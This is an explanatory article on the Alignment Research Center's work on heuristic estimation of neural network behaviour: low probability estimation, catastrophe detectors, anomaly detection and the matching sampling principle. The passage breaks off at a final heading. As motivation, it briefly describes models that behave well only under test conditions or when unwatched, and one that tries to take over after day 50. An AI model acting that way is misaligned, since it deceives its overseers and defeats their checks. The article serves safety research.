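# Whether heuristic estimation can scale to large neural networks

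## What heuristic estimation is and why alignment researchers want it

Heuristic estimation predicts how a computation behaves on average by reasoning about its structure instead of running it many times. For a neural network, this means using the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to estimate, for example, how large the network's output is on average or how often it produces a particular kind of output. A proof would settle such a question, but usually nobody can find one for a large network. A heuristic estimate comes with a reason for its answer, which an experiment does not provide, though that reason may be wrong.

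Much of the work on applying heuristic estimation to neural networks comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC is interested in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and especially in dangerous behaviour so rare that people could not feasibly run enough tests to find it. No one yet knows whether the method can work on networks of the size people actually use. Its firmest results on neural networks so far are for untrained ones with random weights.

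### The presumption of independence

A heuristic argument is reasoning that gives a quantitative estimate from stated simplifying assumptions, without proving it. Scientists make such arguments all the time. To estimate how fast heat spreads through a room, one can treat the velocities of different air molecules as unrelated, and the answer comes out about right even though the molecules do collide. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, picked out the assumption that many of these arguments share. If X and Y are two quantities, and one has no information about how they relate, take the average of their product to be the product of their averages:

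E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y]

This is only a default, and anyone who later notices a connection between X and Y has to revise the estimate, possibly by a lot. The three authors credited the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the idea in nearly the same form. They asked whether the habit could be turned into a procedure, which they called a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity, and possibly some arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which can't confirm anything until it receives a valid proof, a heuristic estimator always returns an answer, and each new argument can change it.

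A number theory example in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* shows how heuristic estimation differs from sampling. What share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, a little over a billion, have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats? For instance, 10 = 2 × 5 has two prime factors and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. If each number scores +1 when its count is even and −1 when it is odd, and S is the average score, then the share is (1 + S)/2, so S = 0 means exactly half.

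One can estimate S by sampling, which means picking m numbers at random and averaging their scores. Suppose m is 1,000, and 480 of the numbers score +1 while 520 score −1. The scores sum to −40, so the estimate of S is −0.04, and the estimated share of numbers that score +1 is 48%.

The mechanistic estimate assumes that a number is as likely to score +1 as −1, and that one number's score carries no information about another's. These assumptions give an estimate of S = 0 before any number is checked. The same thousand numbers still have scores that add up to −40, but under these assumptions that sum is no evidence about the remaining billion, so the best guess is still that their scores cancel. The mechanistic estimate therefore takes the same work and uses the same sum, but divides it by 2³⁰ instead of 1,000, which gives about −0.00000004.

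If the two assumptions hold, the mechanistic estimate is typically about a thousand times closer than the sampling estimate. The total of all 2³⁰ scores then behaves like heads minus tails in 2³⁰ coin flips, which is typically within about √(2³⁰) = 32,768 of zero. That makes the true S about 0.00003 in size, and the mechanistic estimate is off by about that much. The sampling estimate is typically off by 1/√1000, or about 0.03. To be as accurate as the mechanistic estimate, the sampler would have to check about 2³⁰ numbers, which is as many as there are.

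The estimate depends entirely on its assumptions. The first has been proved. The second, read literally, is false, because doubling a number adds exactly one prime factor, so 2n always has the opposite score to n. This is a new argument that the estimator should take into account, though it barely changes the answer in this case. The coin-flip picture requires the total to stay small, and a recent result supports this. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which several proof-checking programs then verified. The hypothesis implies that the total grows roughly like the square root of the number of terms, as the coin-flip picture predicts, but it does not imply that the scores are independent.

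ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the object's structure and never from the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. The term has no formal definition. Randomness is allowed, so the mechanistic estimator above could choose its thousand numbers at random, as long as it does not extrapolate from them.

This rule can look perverse. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a function on n-bit strings where a crude argument suggests an average output of 0. An estimator tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, practically zero, because no structural reason connects those hundred inputs to the rest. If the function always returns 1, the mechanistic estimate stays badly wrong until someone explains why the output is constant. ARC conjectures that a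 suitable explanation always exists, and that some mechanistic estimator given that explanation does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

### Why sampling misses rare events

For ordinary questions, sampling is very hard to improve on. If you run a network on N random inputs and average the outputs, the mean squared error (the average squared gap between estimate and truth) is the variance of the output divided by N. For an event with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). So if p is one half, 10,000 runs give a typical error of half a percentage point, and 40,000 runs give a quarter of a point. For a given variance, the error doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs.

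Now let p be 10⁻¹⁸. The chance of seeing the event even once in a million runs is one in a trillion, so the estimate will almost certainly be zero. Its absolute error is only 10⁻¹⁸, but a million runs would almost certainly also give zero if p were 10⁻⁹, which is a billion times higher. For a catastrophe, we want to know the ratio. Seeing the event once on average would take 10¹⁸ runs, or about 32,000 years at a million runs per second.

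An event that is rare in testing may be common after deployment, because its rate depends on the distribution of inputs. For example, a model might misbehave only on a specific cue that random test inputs almost never contain but that appears every day in deployment. Sampling assumes that unseen inputs resemble the sampled ones, and this assumption fails for a model that behaves well only under test conditions.

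### A catastrophe detector and training against it

The use that ARC has in mind begins with a catastrophe detector, a classifier C that returns 1 if an output of the model M is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. One could build it from a group of language models that investigate each output at length. Then comes adversarial training, with two processes running against each other. One searches for a distribution D of inputs on which the detector fires as often as possible. The other adjusts M so that the detector fires as seldom as possible. Both need the same number, the probability that M's output sets off the detector on an input from D:

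E[C(M(x))], for x drawn from D

ARC regards this as a starting point with at least two serious gaps. First, if M is more capable than C, it could find catastrophic outputs that the detector passes as harmless. ARC believes its research can help with that too, but treats the problem separately. Second, sampling can't measure very low failure rates. Once training has removed the common failures, sampling keeps returning zero, which gives neither process a useful signal. A change to the weights that lowers the failure rate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸ looks the same as a change that does nothing.

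Knowledge of structure could fill this second gap, and ARC gives a toy example. Suppose researchers learn from studying the detector that it fires only when three conditions all hold, and from studying the model and the inputs that the three are independent. If each condition holds with probability 10⁻⁶, all three hold together with probability 10⁻¹⁸. About a million samples, with one expected hit, would give an order-of-magnitude estimate for one condition, so all three would need about 3 million. Sampling the combined event directly would need roughly 10¹⁸. Using a hundred times as many samples for each condition, or 300 million in total, would bring each of the three estimates to within about 10%.

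The weak point is the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If they have a common cause (say, all of them hold whenever the model finds signs that nobody is watching), the true probability could be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate, and we couldn't detect this from the three separate rates. Training the network to lower the estimate makes the problem worse, because it will find weights for which the estimate is wrong as readily as weights for which the catastrophe really is rare. So the estimator has to stay accurate even when the network is trained against it. ARC intends to address this by watching the training run, recording structure as it enters the weights, and passing the record to the estimator as advice, meaning extra information that describes how the network is built. In the toy example, the advice would have to include the common cause.

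Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a model gives an output too rare to appear in a feasible sample. The training scheme depends on this task because the scheme has to distinguish a small rate from a far smaller one.

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an input when the model's behaviour on it comes from a different mechanism than the one that explained its behaviour in training, even if the behaviour looks acceptable. In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Daniel Filan asked Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, about a model that behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over. Xu answered that the model's check on the date gives the same result throughout training, so the first different result is already an anomaly, whatever the model does next.

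### How ARC's work developed

The 2022 paper left the search for a good heuristic estimator as an open problem, and ARC had no benchmark for judging whether an estimate was good enough until 2025, when it adopted the goal of matching or beating sampling with the same amount of compute. That May, Hilton (2025) highlighted in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* three posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, on the difficulties of finding explanations, anomaly detection and low probability estimation. ARC has since given anomaly detection lower priority because nobody has turned the hope behind it into a precise conjecture. A year later, Hilton (2026) announced in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that a method called cumulant propagation had produced estimates for wide random networks that beat sampling. He compared the result to part of the "base case" of a proof by induction,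 with trained networks as the much harder step to come. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, returned to lead ARC in 2026. He also joined OpenAI's board, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He justifies backing an ambitious theoretical project by pointing to the weakness of the alternatives. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published that November by Patel (2026), he gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligent AI under control. In December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a stronger conjecture they had spent about a person-year on. ARC has since shifted effort towards conceptual work, writing and infrastructure because it expects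 AI systems to do more of the technical problem-solving soon.

### Explanations that people need not understand

Heuristic estimation overlaps with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. But most interpretability research aims for an explanation that a person can follow, and accepts that it will be partial, while ARC wants a complete explanation and doesn't need a person to be able to follow it. ARC expects trained networks to contain mathematical structure far too complicated for anyone to understand, so the explanation would be written in a formal language and perhaps be as long as the network and no easier to read. An algorithm would take the explanation as input and compute the estimate. The three-conditions example is misleading in this respect, because anyone can understand it.

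Other researchers have drawn a different lesson from the complexity of networks. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved during 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress by experiment. ARC has kept the ambitious goal but no longer requires explanations that people can read. This removes a safeguard, because a person looking over a readable explanation can notice that something is missing, such as a common cause behind three supposedly independent conditions. Trust in an unreadable explanation has to come from how the estimator works and how accurate its estimates have been where someone could check them.

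## Formal conditions for a calibrated estimate

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration has a less clear meaning for a neural network's average output. The weights and the distribution of inputs determine that number, so we can be unsure of it only because the exact calculation would take too long.

The sixth decimal digit of √101, which is 5, is a smaller example. Someone who hasn't worked it out can reasonably treat all ten digits as equally likely and guess their average, 4.5. Calibration is a property of a collection of guesses, not of a single guess like this one. Guessing 4.5 is about right on average over the square roots of many whole numbers, but it is always too high for perfect squares such as 100, 121 and 144, because the sixth decimal digit of their square roots is 0. Calibration therefore depends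 on which collection one averages over, and a trained network could belong to many different collections.

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues wrote that a heuristic estimator's outputs "need not be calibrated" and asked only that the outputs fit together sensibly. They also distinguished errors due to chance from errors due to a connection that nobody has noticed yet, which they called defeasibility.

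Suppose we want to estimate how many pairs of consecutive whole numbers below a billion are both prime. By the usual approximation, about one number in 21 is prime, so presuming independence gives roughly 2.3 million pairs. If pairs occurred at random at that rate, the count would typically be within a couple of thousand of the estimate. The true count is one, the pair 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. An error bar calculated from the assumptions accounts only for random variation under those assumptions.

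### Six properties that no known estimator has

Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π. The 2022 paper asked for six properties:

- Constants: G(c | Π) = c for any fixed number c.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).
- Respect for proofs: anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments come with it.
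- Irrelevant arguments leave the estimate alone.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments leaves it alone too.
- Presumption of independence: G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)·G(Y | Π), unless an argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related.

The properties about irrelevance and independence are informal because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". The three authors knew of no estimator with all six properties, but they didn't prove that none exists.

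The conditions deliberately exclude a seventh property, that every valid argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the initial estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has doubled the error. Someone who selects valid arguments in order to mislead will usually succeed.

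Cumulant propagation, the method behind ARC's later results on random networks, has every property on the list except respect for proofs. It carries means, covariances and higher-order statistics through a calculation and sets any statistic it doesn't track to zero. Take three variables X, Y and Z with mean 0 and variance 1, where X and Y have covariance 0.9, Y and Z have covariance 0.9, and nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. With a zero in the gap, the estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

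6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2

and a square can't be negative on average. A better default fills the gap with 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which brings the estimate to 0.42. For missing covariances this repair is affordable. For higher-order statistics the authors knew of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. Rounding negative answers up to zero throws away the work that went into them, and in its simple form it breaks linearity. This matters for rare events, because the same fault can produce probabilities below 0.

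In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) built an estimator for Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates such as AND and OR. The estimator lists the constraints that linearity and respect for proofs place on its estimates, then uses linear programming to find numbers that satisfy them all. So the two properties are compatible for circuits. But they still allow a lot of bad behaviour. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues noted in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) that uninformative arguments can change this estimator's answers. They looked for a further property that would rule out such estimators.

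### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

The candidate condition was the principle of unpredictable errors, under which a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which someone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now.

The most direct way to formalize this is iterated estimation. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ inside it,

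G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

Iterated estimation requires the estimator's current estimate to equal its estimate of what it will output after receiving more arguments. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no arguments, the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A calculation showing that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and another showing that the second is 4 lowers it to 90. After all twenty calculations, it reaches the true sum, 78. Before the second calculation, the estimator's estimate of its next output must be 90.5, even though that output will be 90.

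A more demanding condition, error orthogonality, says that the estimator should find no correlation between its error on Y and its own estimate of any other quantity X. For any sets Π₁ and Π₂ inside Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

If this fails, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

Both conditions require the estimator to estimate its own output, and this causes two problems. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation through a special rule that detects questions about the estimator and returns the required answer. The conditions also give little help in finding an estimator, because even the simplest equation they imply contains the still-unknown estimator's code.

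The authors therefore tried replacing the outer G with an ordinary average over a distribution D of similar quantities. An estimator f is X-accurate over D if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0, for Y drawn from D

Here X is a predictor, an easily computed quantity that may help in estimating Y. When X = 1, the condition requires the errors to average to zero. When X = f(Y), it requires the errors to be uncorrelated with the estimates, which the authors call self-accuracy. For example, let Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and let f(Y) = 3b. The error is 2a, which averages to zero and is uncorrelated with 3b, so f meets the condition in both cases. It does not meet the condition for X = a, because adding 2a to the estimate would make it exact.

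Linear regression gives an estimator that is accurate for any list of predictors and also self-accurate. This seems to offer a general way to merge arguments, by treating each argument's estimate as a predictor and using regression to set the weights.

### Two problems where accuracy breaks down

The first test was to estimate the average product of n jointly normal variables (correlated variables with bell-shaped distributions) that all have mean zero. For four variables with covariances Σ the exact answer is

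Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃

with one term for each way of splitting the variables into pairs. Twenty variables have 654,729,075 such terms. A heuristic argument can add up some of them, and the estimate then treats the rest as zero.

If one argument computes the first two terms of the four-variable sum and another computes the last two, adding their results counts the middle term twice. When D draws the covariances independently from a standard normal distribution, regression gives each argument a weight of 2/3. If the arguments had no term in common, each would get a weight of 1. The right weights depend on the size of the overlap, and for large n a compact argument can cover exponentially many terms. Christiano and colleagues proved in 2024 that calculating the overlap is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large logic puzzle. Their method estimates the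 overlap by sampling, but it may need exponentially many samples when two arguments cover nearly the same terms. They conjectured that no efficient way of merging such arguments is exactly accurate.

In the second test the merge is easy to compute and the trouble lies in what comes out. The permanent of a 3 × 3 matrix is a sum of six products, one for each way of choosing three entries with no two in the same row or column. For large matrices it is also #P-hard, but the presumption of independence gives three quick estimates:

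- The matrix estimate treats the three entries as random picks from the whole matrix. It is 6 times the cube of the average entry.
- The row estimate takes one random entry from each row. It is 6 times the product of the three row averages.
- The column estimate does the same with columns.

If D draws every entry from a standard normal distribution, the regression merge for 3 × 3 matrices works out at about

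0.87 × (row estimate + column estimate) − 0.30 × (matrix estimate)

The merged estimate's errors average to zero and have no correlation with any of the three estimates, so it passes every accuracy test. But for a 3×3 matrix with a 9 in one corner and zeros everywhere else, it gives an impossible value. The average entry is 1, so the matrix estimate is 6. Two rows and two columns contain only zeros, so the row and column estimates are both 0. The merged estimate is therefore −0.30 × 6, or about −1.8. The permanent of a matrix with no negative entries can't be negative, and here it is 0.

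A sensible estimator should be able to take this objection into account. For matrices without negative entries, a natural way to do so is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the matrix estimate. The matrix estimate doesn't account for the rule about rows or the rule about columns, so this corrects it by one factor for each. In the example this gives 0 × 0 / 6 = 0, which is right. Yet this estimator is not accurate. Over the sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of zeros and ones, the true permanent averages 0.50 and the estimate averages 0.41 (taking it as 0 for the all-zero matrix). Over normally distributed entries it isn't well defined, because the matrix estimate can be zero when the other two are not.

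The accuracy condition therefore allows the formula that gives −1.8 and rules out the one that makes sense. Returning a fixed number whenever a matrix has no negative entries would patch the regression, but it would ignore all three estimates in exactly the cases at issue. The authors gave up on accuracy as a formal version of their principle. They thought its greatest weakness was perhaps that the choice of D is arbitrary. The weights 0.87 and −0.30 come from matrices in which about half the entries are negative, and a different D would give different weights. They still believe that a good estimator would have unpredictable errors, but they have no formal statement of this that satisfies them. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on the paper explained that most of the center's effort in 2024 had already gone into modelling the statistics of a network's activations, which is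 a different approach.

These results don't rule out good estimates for neural networks. The hardness result concerns exact merges in the worst case, and an estimator might do well on networks without needing an exact merge. But there is still no test that an estimate for a single trained network could pass or fail without someone first choosing a set of networks to compare it with.

### Surprise accounting

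Good merging would still leave the problem of cherry-picked arguments. If Y is a long sum and an argument computes only the positive terms, every step is correct and the estimate may be far too high. A partial remedy is to charge for each step, so that a search for explanations favours short ones that account for a lot. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* sets out a way to do this:

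total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left given the explanation

An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly calling a fair coin flip carries one bit. An explanation's surprise is roughly the number of times something in it worked out for no apparent reason.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with 8 inputs that looks random but outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output is treated as a coin flip, which leaves 256 bits to explain. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noting this takes 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, to explain. Next, the NOT gates in the top half of the circuit follow a regular pattern relative to those in the bottom half. Checking this takes 15 more bits and raises the estimated share of TRUE outputs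 only slightly. Finally, every AND in one half is matched with an OR in the other. Checking this takes 7 more bits and fully explains the outputs, since the bottom half is then the exact negation of the top half, and a statement or its negation is always true.

| What the explanation includes | Bits spent | Bits left | Total | Estimated share of TRUE | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
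| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 | 0.78 | 0.048 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 | 1 | 0 |

Checking all 256 inputs one by one would also prove the result, but it would take 256 bits and would not explain why every check comes out TRUE.

Squared error can fall substantially while total surprise barely changes. The pattern of NOT gates cuts the squared error by almost a quarter but lowers the total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit. Sampling ten inputs would bring the squared error to zero and leave the total surprise at 256 bits. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, defines full understanding through surprise accounting, as an explanation with no more bits of total surprise than the bits of optimization that went into selecting the network.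 In practice, ARC uses mean squared error for a given amount of computation, which is easier to measure and closer to what low probability estimation requires.

Both measures depend on the choice of comparison set. Counting the OR gate as 1 bit assumes that AND and OR were equally likely beforehand, and someone who thought OR gates were more common would count it as less than 1 bit. A single estimate can have a low squared error by luck, so ARC averages the error over networks trained from different random starting points, or over copies of one network with noise added to the weights.

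### Three kinds of calibration

An estimator can be calibrated on average over random networks. To test this, one draws many sets of weights, estimates the same quantity for each network, and checks that the errors are small and average to about zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) measures mean squared error over random draws of the weights, for untrained networks.

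An estimator can also be calibrated over typical questions about one network. The weights stay fixed, and the questions are about how often the network gives different outputs on different input distributions. This doesn't follow from calibration over random networks. Suppose an estimator is 10% too low on every question about one network and 10% too high on every question about another. The errors cancel across the pair, but a company that deploys only one of the networks gets errors that all point the same way. This could easily happen with a trained network if the estimator misses a common cause. Even if 90% of an estimator's ranges contain the true value, its range for the question about catastrophe may be one of the 10% that don't.

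For rare events, calibration has to be relative, meaning that the ratio of the estimate to the true probability should be close to 1. An estimator can do well on average over random networks and still get this ratio badly wrong. Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 networks a catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹² on a random input, and in the remaining one it has probability 10⁻⁶. The average is about 10⁻⁹. An estimator that ignores the weights and returns this average for every network has errors that average to zero, and it is self-accurate because its output never varies, but each estimate is off by a factor of about 1,000.

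The constant estimate's mean squared error also looks good. It is about (10⁻⁶)²/1,000, or 10⁻¹⁵, and nearly all of it comes from the one dangerous network. Sampling with N runs per network has a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁹/N, so it needs a million runs on each network to do equally well. Yet the constant estimate is a thousand times too high for 999 of the networks and a thousand times too low for the dangerous one. A million runs on the dangerous network would have a 63% chance of producing at least one catastrophe, while the constant estimate is the same for every network and so can't identify the dangerous one.

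Scoring estimators by their typical ratio wouldn't fix this. An estimator that returned 10⁻¹² every time would be exactly right for 999 of the 1,000 networks but a million times too low for the one that matters.

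## The conjecture that reasoning from structure can match sampling

ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator with suitable advice can do at least as well as sampling. Much depends on this conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, because nobody has found a formal test that separates good estimators from bad ones. ARC has several versions of the principle because the most natural one has a loophole.

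### The first version and its loophole

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center uses these symbols:

- M is an architecture, meaning the layout of a network before anyone has set its weights.
- θ is the parameters (the weights), and |θ| is their size.
- M_θ is the network with those parameters. It turns a string x of n random bits into a number. In the safety application, M_θ includes the catastrophe detector.
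- π is the advice.
- ε is the tolerance, which sets the number of samples to compete with at 1/ε². A tolerance of 0.01 means 10,000 samples.
- G_M is the estimator. One estimator has to serve the whole architecture.

The first version claims that every architecture M has an estimator G_M, and that every θ has advice π of length at most O(|θ|), such that for all ε > 0:

1. G_M runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
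2. (G_M(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var_x[M_θ(x)].
3. G_M is mechanistic.

Here O(…) means "at most some constant times", Time(M_θ) is the time for one run of the network, and E_x and Var_x are the average and variance over random x. So the estimator may run for about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error must be no larger than the average squared error of sampling with that many runs. To cover realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals, M can include a generative model that produces them from random bits.

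ARC limits the length of the advice because it wants to build the advice alongside the network, and long advice would slow training. Its other reason is that it thinks an object with far more structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence.

The loophole is that the advice can contain the answer. For example, the advice could be "The average output is 0.137." This is short, and an estimator that copies the number from it is fast and accurate without using any of the network's structure.

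ARC's repair is to give the network a second input, the context c, which works like a question about the network. For a chatbot, c might describe the situation and x might supply the randomness in the rest of the conversation. The advice has to be ready before anyone draws c, and the second condition becomes an average over random contexts:

E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

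A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values. The advice for a network with a billion parameters can hold perhaps a billion answers, a negligible share of the total. But a ten-bit context has only 1,024 values, so a table of answers would still fit in the advice. The repair therefore works only when contexts are long.

The estimator can't be accurate on every context c, because c might encode an arbitrary program for M to run, and π can't depend on c. It can therefore satisfy the principle and still be badly wrong on a few contexts. This is a problem for ARC's training scheme, where one process searches for the inputs that cause the most trouble. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* lists adversarially chosen networks as an open problem, and suggests that the estimator would probably need a record of how the adversary chose them.

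### Building the advice during training

The repaired version says only that good advice exists. This is no help to a developer who has a trained network and no advice, since nobody can search through every string of a billion bits. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version, which adds two algorithms:

- T is the training algorithm. It turns a random seed s, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data, into parameters θ = T(s).
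- Expl is the explaining algorithm. It turns the same seed into advice π = Expl(s), in time O(Time(T)).

For every T there must be an Expl such that the estimator is mechanistic, keeps to the same time limit and satisfies

E_{c,s}[(G_M(T(s), Expl(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]]

Because Expl has the seed, it can follow the training run step by step and add to the advice as the weights gain structure. If this takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. The earlier version of the conjecture is the special case where both algorithms have unlimited computing power, so T can pick the worst possible parameters and Expl can pick the most helpful advice. ARC thinks that whatever limits on time or memory apply to T, some Expl can work within the same limits.

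The conjecture still claims only that Expl exists, so someone has to find it. But they would need to find it only once for each training method, and could then use it on every network the method produces. The error bound is an average over seeds, so it covers typical training runs but guarantees nothing about a particular one, such as a company's only training run of its largest model.

By 2026 ARC was conjecturing more broadly that, given the training trajectory, a mechanistic estimator should be able to match any estimation procedure, including sampling methods much cleverer than plain averaging. This nearly follows from the original principle. Suppose someone has a clever, unbiased sampler for a network's average output. The sampler is itself a program, with its coin flips as the input x. Its average output is the number we want, and its variance is low because the sampler is good. Applied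 to this program with ε = 1, the principle implies that a mechanistic estimator can do as well as the sampler in about the time of one run.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* calls the broad conjecture bold and gives chess as an example. One could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning from the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of their strategies, without having them play.

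### Why the goal is only to match sampling

ARC explains its modest goal with a circuit that takes 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1. By a simple argument, the average output should be about 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. If the 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent, fair coin flips, their average would almost certainly differ from 0.5 by less than a trillionth, so the gap must have an explanation. Running the circuit on about 10,000 random inputs would be enough to detect the gap.

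One possible explanation is that different gates share inputs. In the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), treating the two halves as independent gives an average of 1/16, but the true average is 1/8 because x₂ appears in both. Advice identifying the shared input makes it possible to correct the estimate without running the circuit.

Another possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the output. The circuit then has just 1,024 distinct cases. If each is like a coin flip, the average will typically be about 1.6 percentage points away from 0.5, and 0.49 is unremarkable. There is no further reason for it. The advice can point out that the other 90 bits don't matter, but the estimator still has to run the cases. It counts the ones it has time for and assumes 0.5 for the rest. The typical errors then work out as follows:

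| Runs | Sampling | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 128 | 4.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 512 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,024 | 1.6 points | 0 |

The mechanistic estimate has its smallest relative advantage at 512 runs, where its typical error is half that of sampling. With few runs, the default of 0.5 is much more accurate than a small sample, and with 1,024 runs the mechanistic estimate is exact. ARC expects that networks will often have a similar middle range, where there is enough compute to run a substantial fraction of the unexplained cases and the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling. For this reason, the principle is only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling.

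ARC expects that a mechanistic estimator that is never worse than sampling will be far better on trained networks, at least when ε isn't tiny. A trained network must have a lot of structure, because it performs far better than a random one, and a mechanistic estimator can use that structure, whereas plain sampling doesn't.

The hope that such an estimator would beat sampling on rare events doesn't follow from the principle. Suppose a catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸ and the estimator competes with a million samples. The principle then allows a typical error of 10⁻¹², a million times the probability. An estimate of zero easily meets that standard, and so does an estimate of 10⁻¹³. To be useful for catastrophes, the estimator would have to beat sampling by many orders of magnitude.

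### The argument for the principle

ARC's case for the train-and-explain version rests on four premises:

1. If a computation behaves in a way that would be very unlikely by chance, there is a reason for it.
2. The reason is short enough to fit in the advice, and an algorithm can make use of it.
3. Once the estimator has taken the reason into account, what remains behaves like unrelated coin flips, so a default guess plus some checking does at least as well as sampling.
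4. An algorithm that follows the training run can write the reason down for about the cost of training.

The first premise comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who calls it the no-coincidence principle. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* illustrates it with the digits of π. Nobody has proved that each digit from 0 to 9 appears a tenth of the time, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for some digits to be more common than others. If 11% of the digits turned out to be 3s, they would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

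Some coincidences need no explanation, because there are so many places to look for them. Hilton gives the example of statements that take 10 bits to specify and each have a 1% chance of being true. There are about a thousand such statements, so around ten will be true by luck. The principle applies only when coincidences turn up much more often than they would by luck.

In *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, DeDeo (2024) finds it puzzling that Gowers's principle works as well as it seems to. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, exponentially many true statements of any given length have no short proof, and adding axioms doesn't get rid of them. If a good reason amounts to a short proof, then many truths have no good reason. DeDeo considers whether a statement can have good reasons without a short proof. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, which in 2024 had no proof but had many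 links to results in other fields. ARC needs something like this to be true in general, because it wants reasons that are weaker than proofs.

DeDeo also points out that the evidence for the principle is mathematicians' testimony, which tends to focus on famous examples and claims that are easy to state. Their everyday work is very different, and the principle may be steering them away from truths there that hold for no good reason. This is a problem for ARC because gradient descent selects networks for low loss, not for being easy to explain.

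The third premise is intuitively appealing because choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. But ARC reasons that if an estimator does worse than sampling after receiving the advice, the advice must have left out some structure. Under that rule, no single failure can count against the principle, and only a long run of failures to find the missing structure would.

For the second and fourth premises, ARC's best guess is that advice should be a kind of compression. If a network's structure makes an estimator inaccurate, someone who understood that structure could describe the network more briefly. ARC would first look for an estimator that works without advice on anything that can't be compressed, then supply the compressed form of everything else as advice. With that advice, a trained network could be treated as a typical member of a narrower family, much as an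 untrained network is a typical member of the family of random networks.

The Alignment Research Center gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without any training data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random seed would reproduce its weights exactly. But running that program means repeating the whole training run, so the advice might also need longer programs that run faster. It is far from clear that anyone could find such programs with only as much compute as training used, which is one of the difficulties Matolcsi raised in 2025.

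### A precise version for reversible circuits

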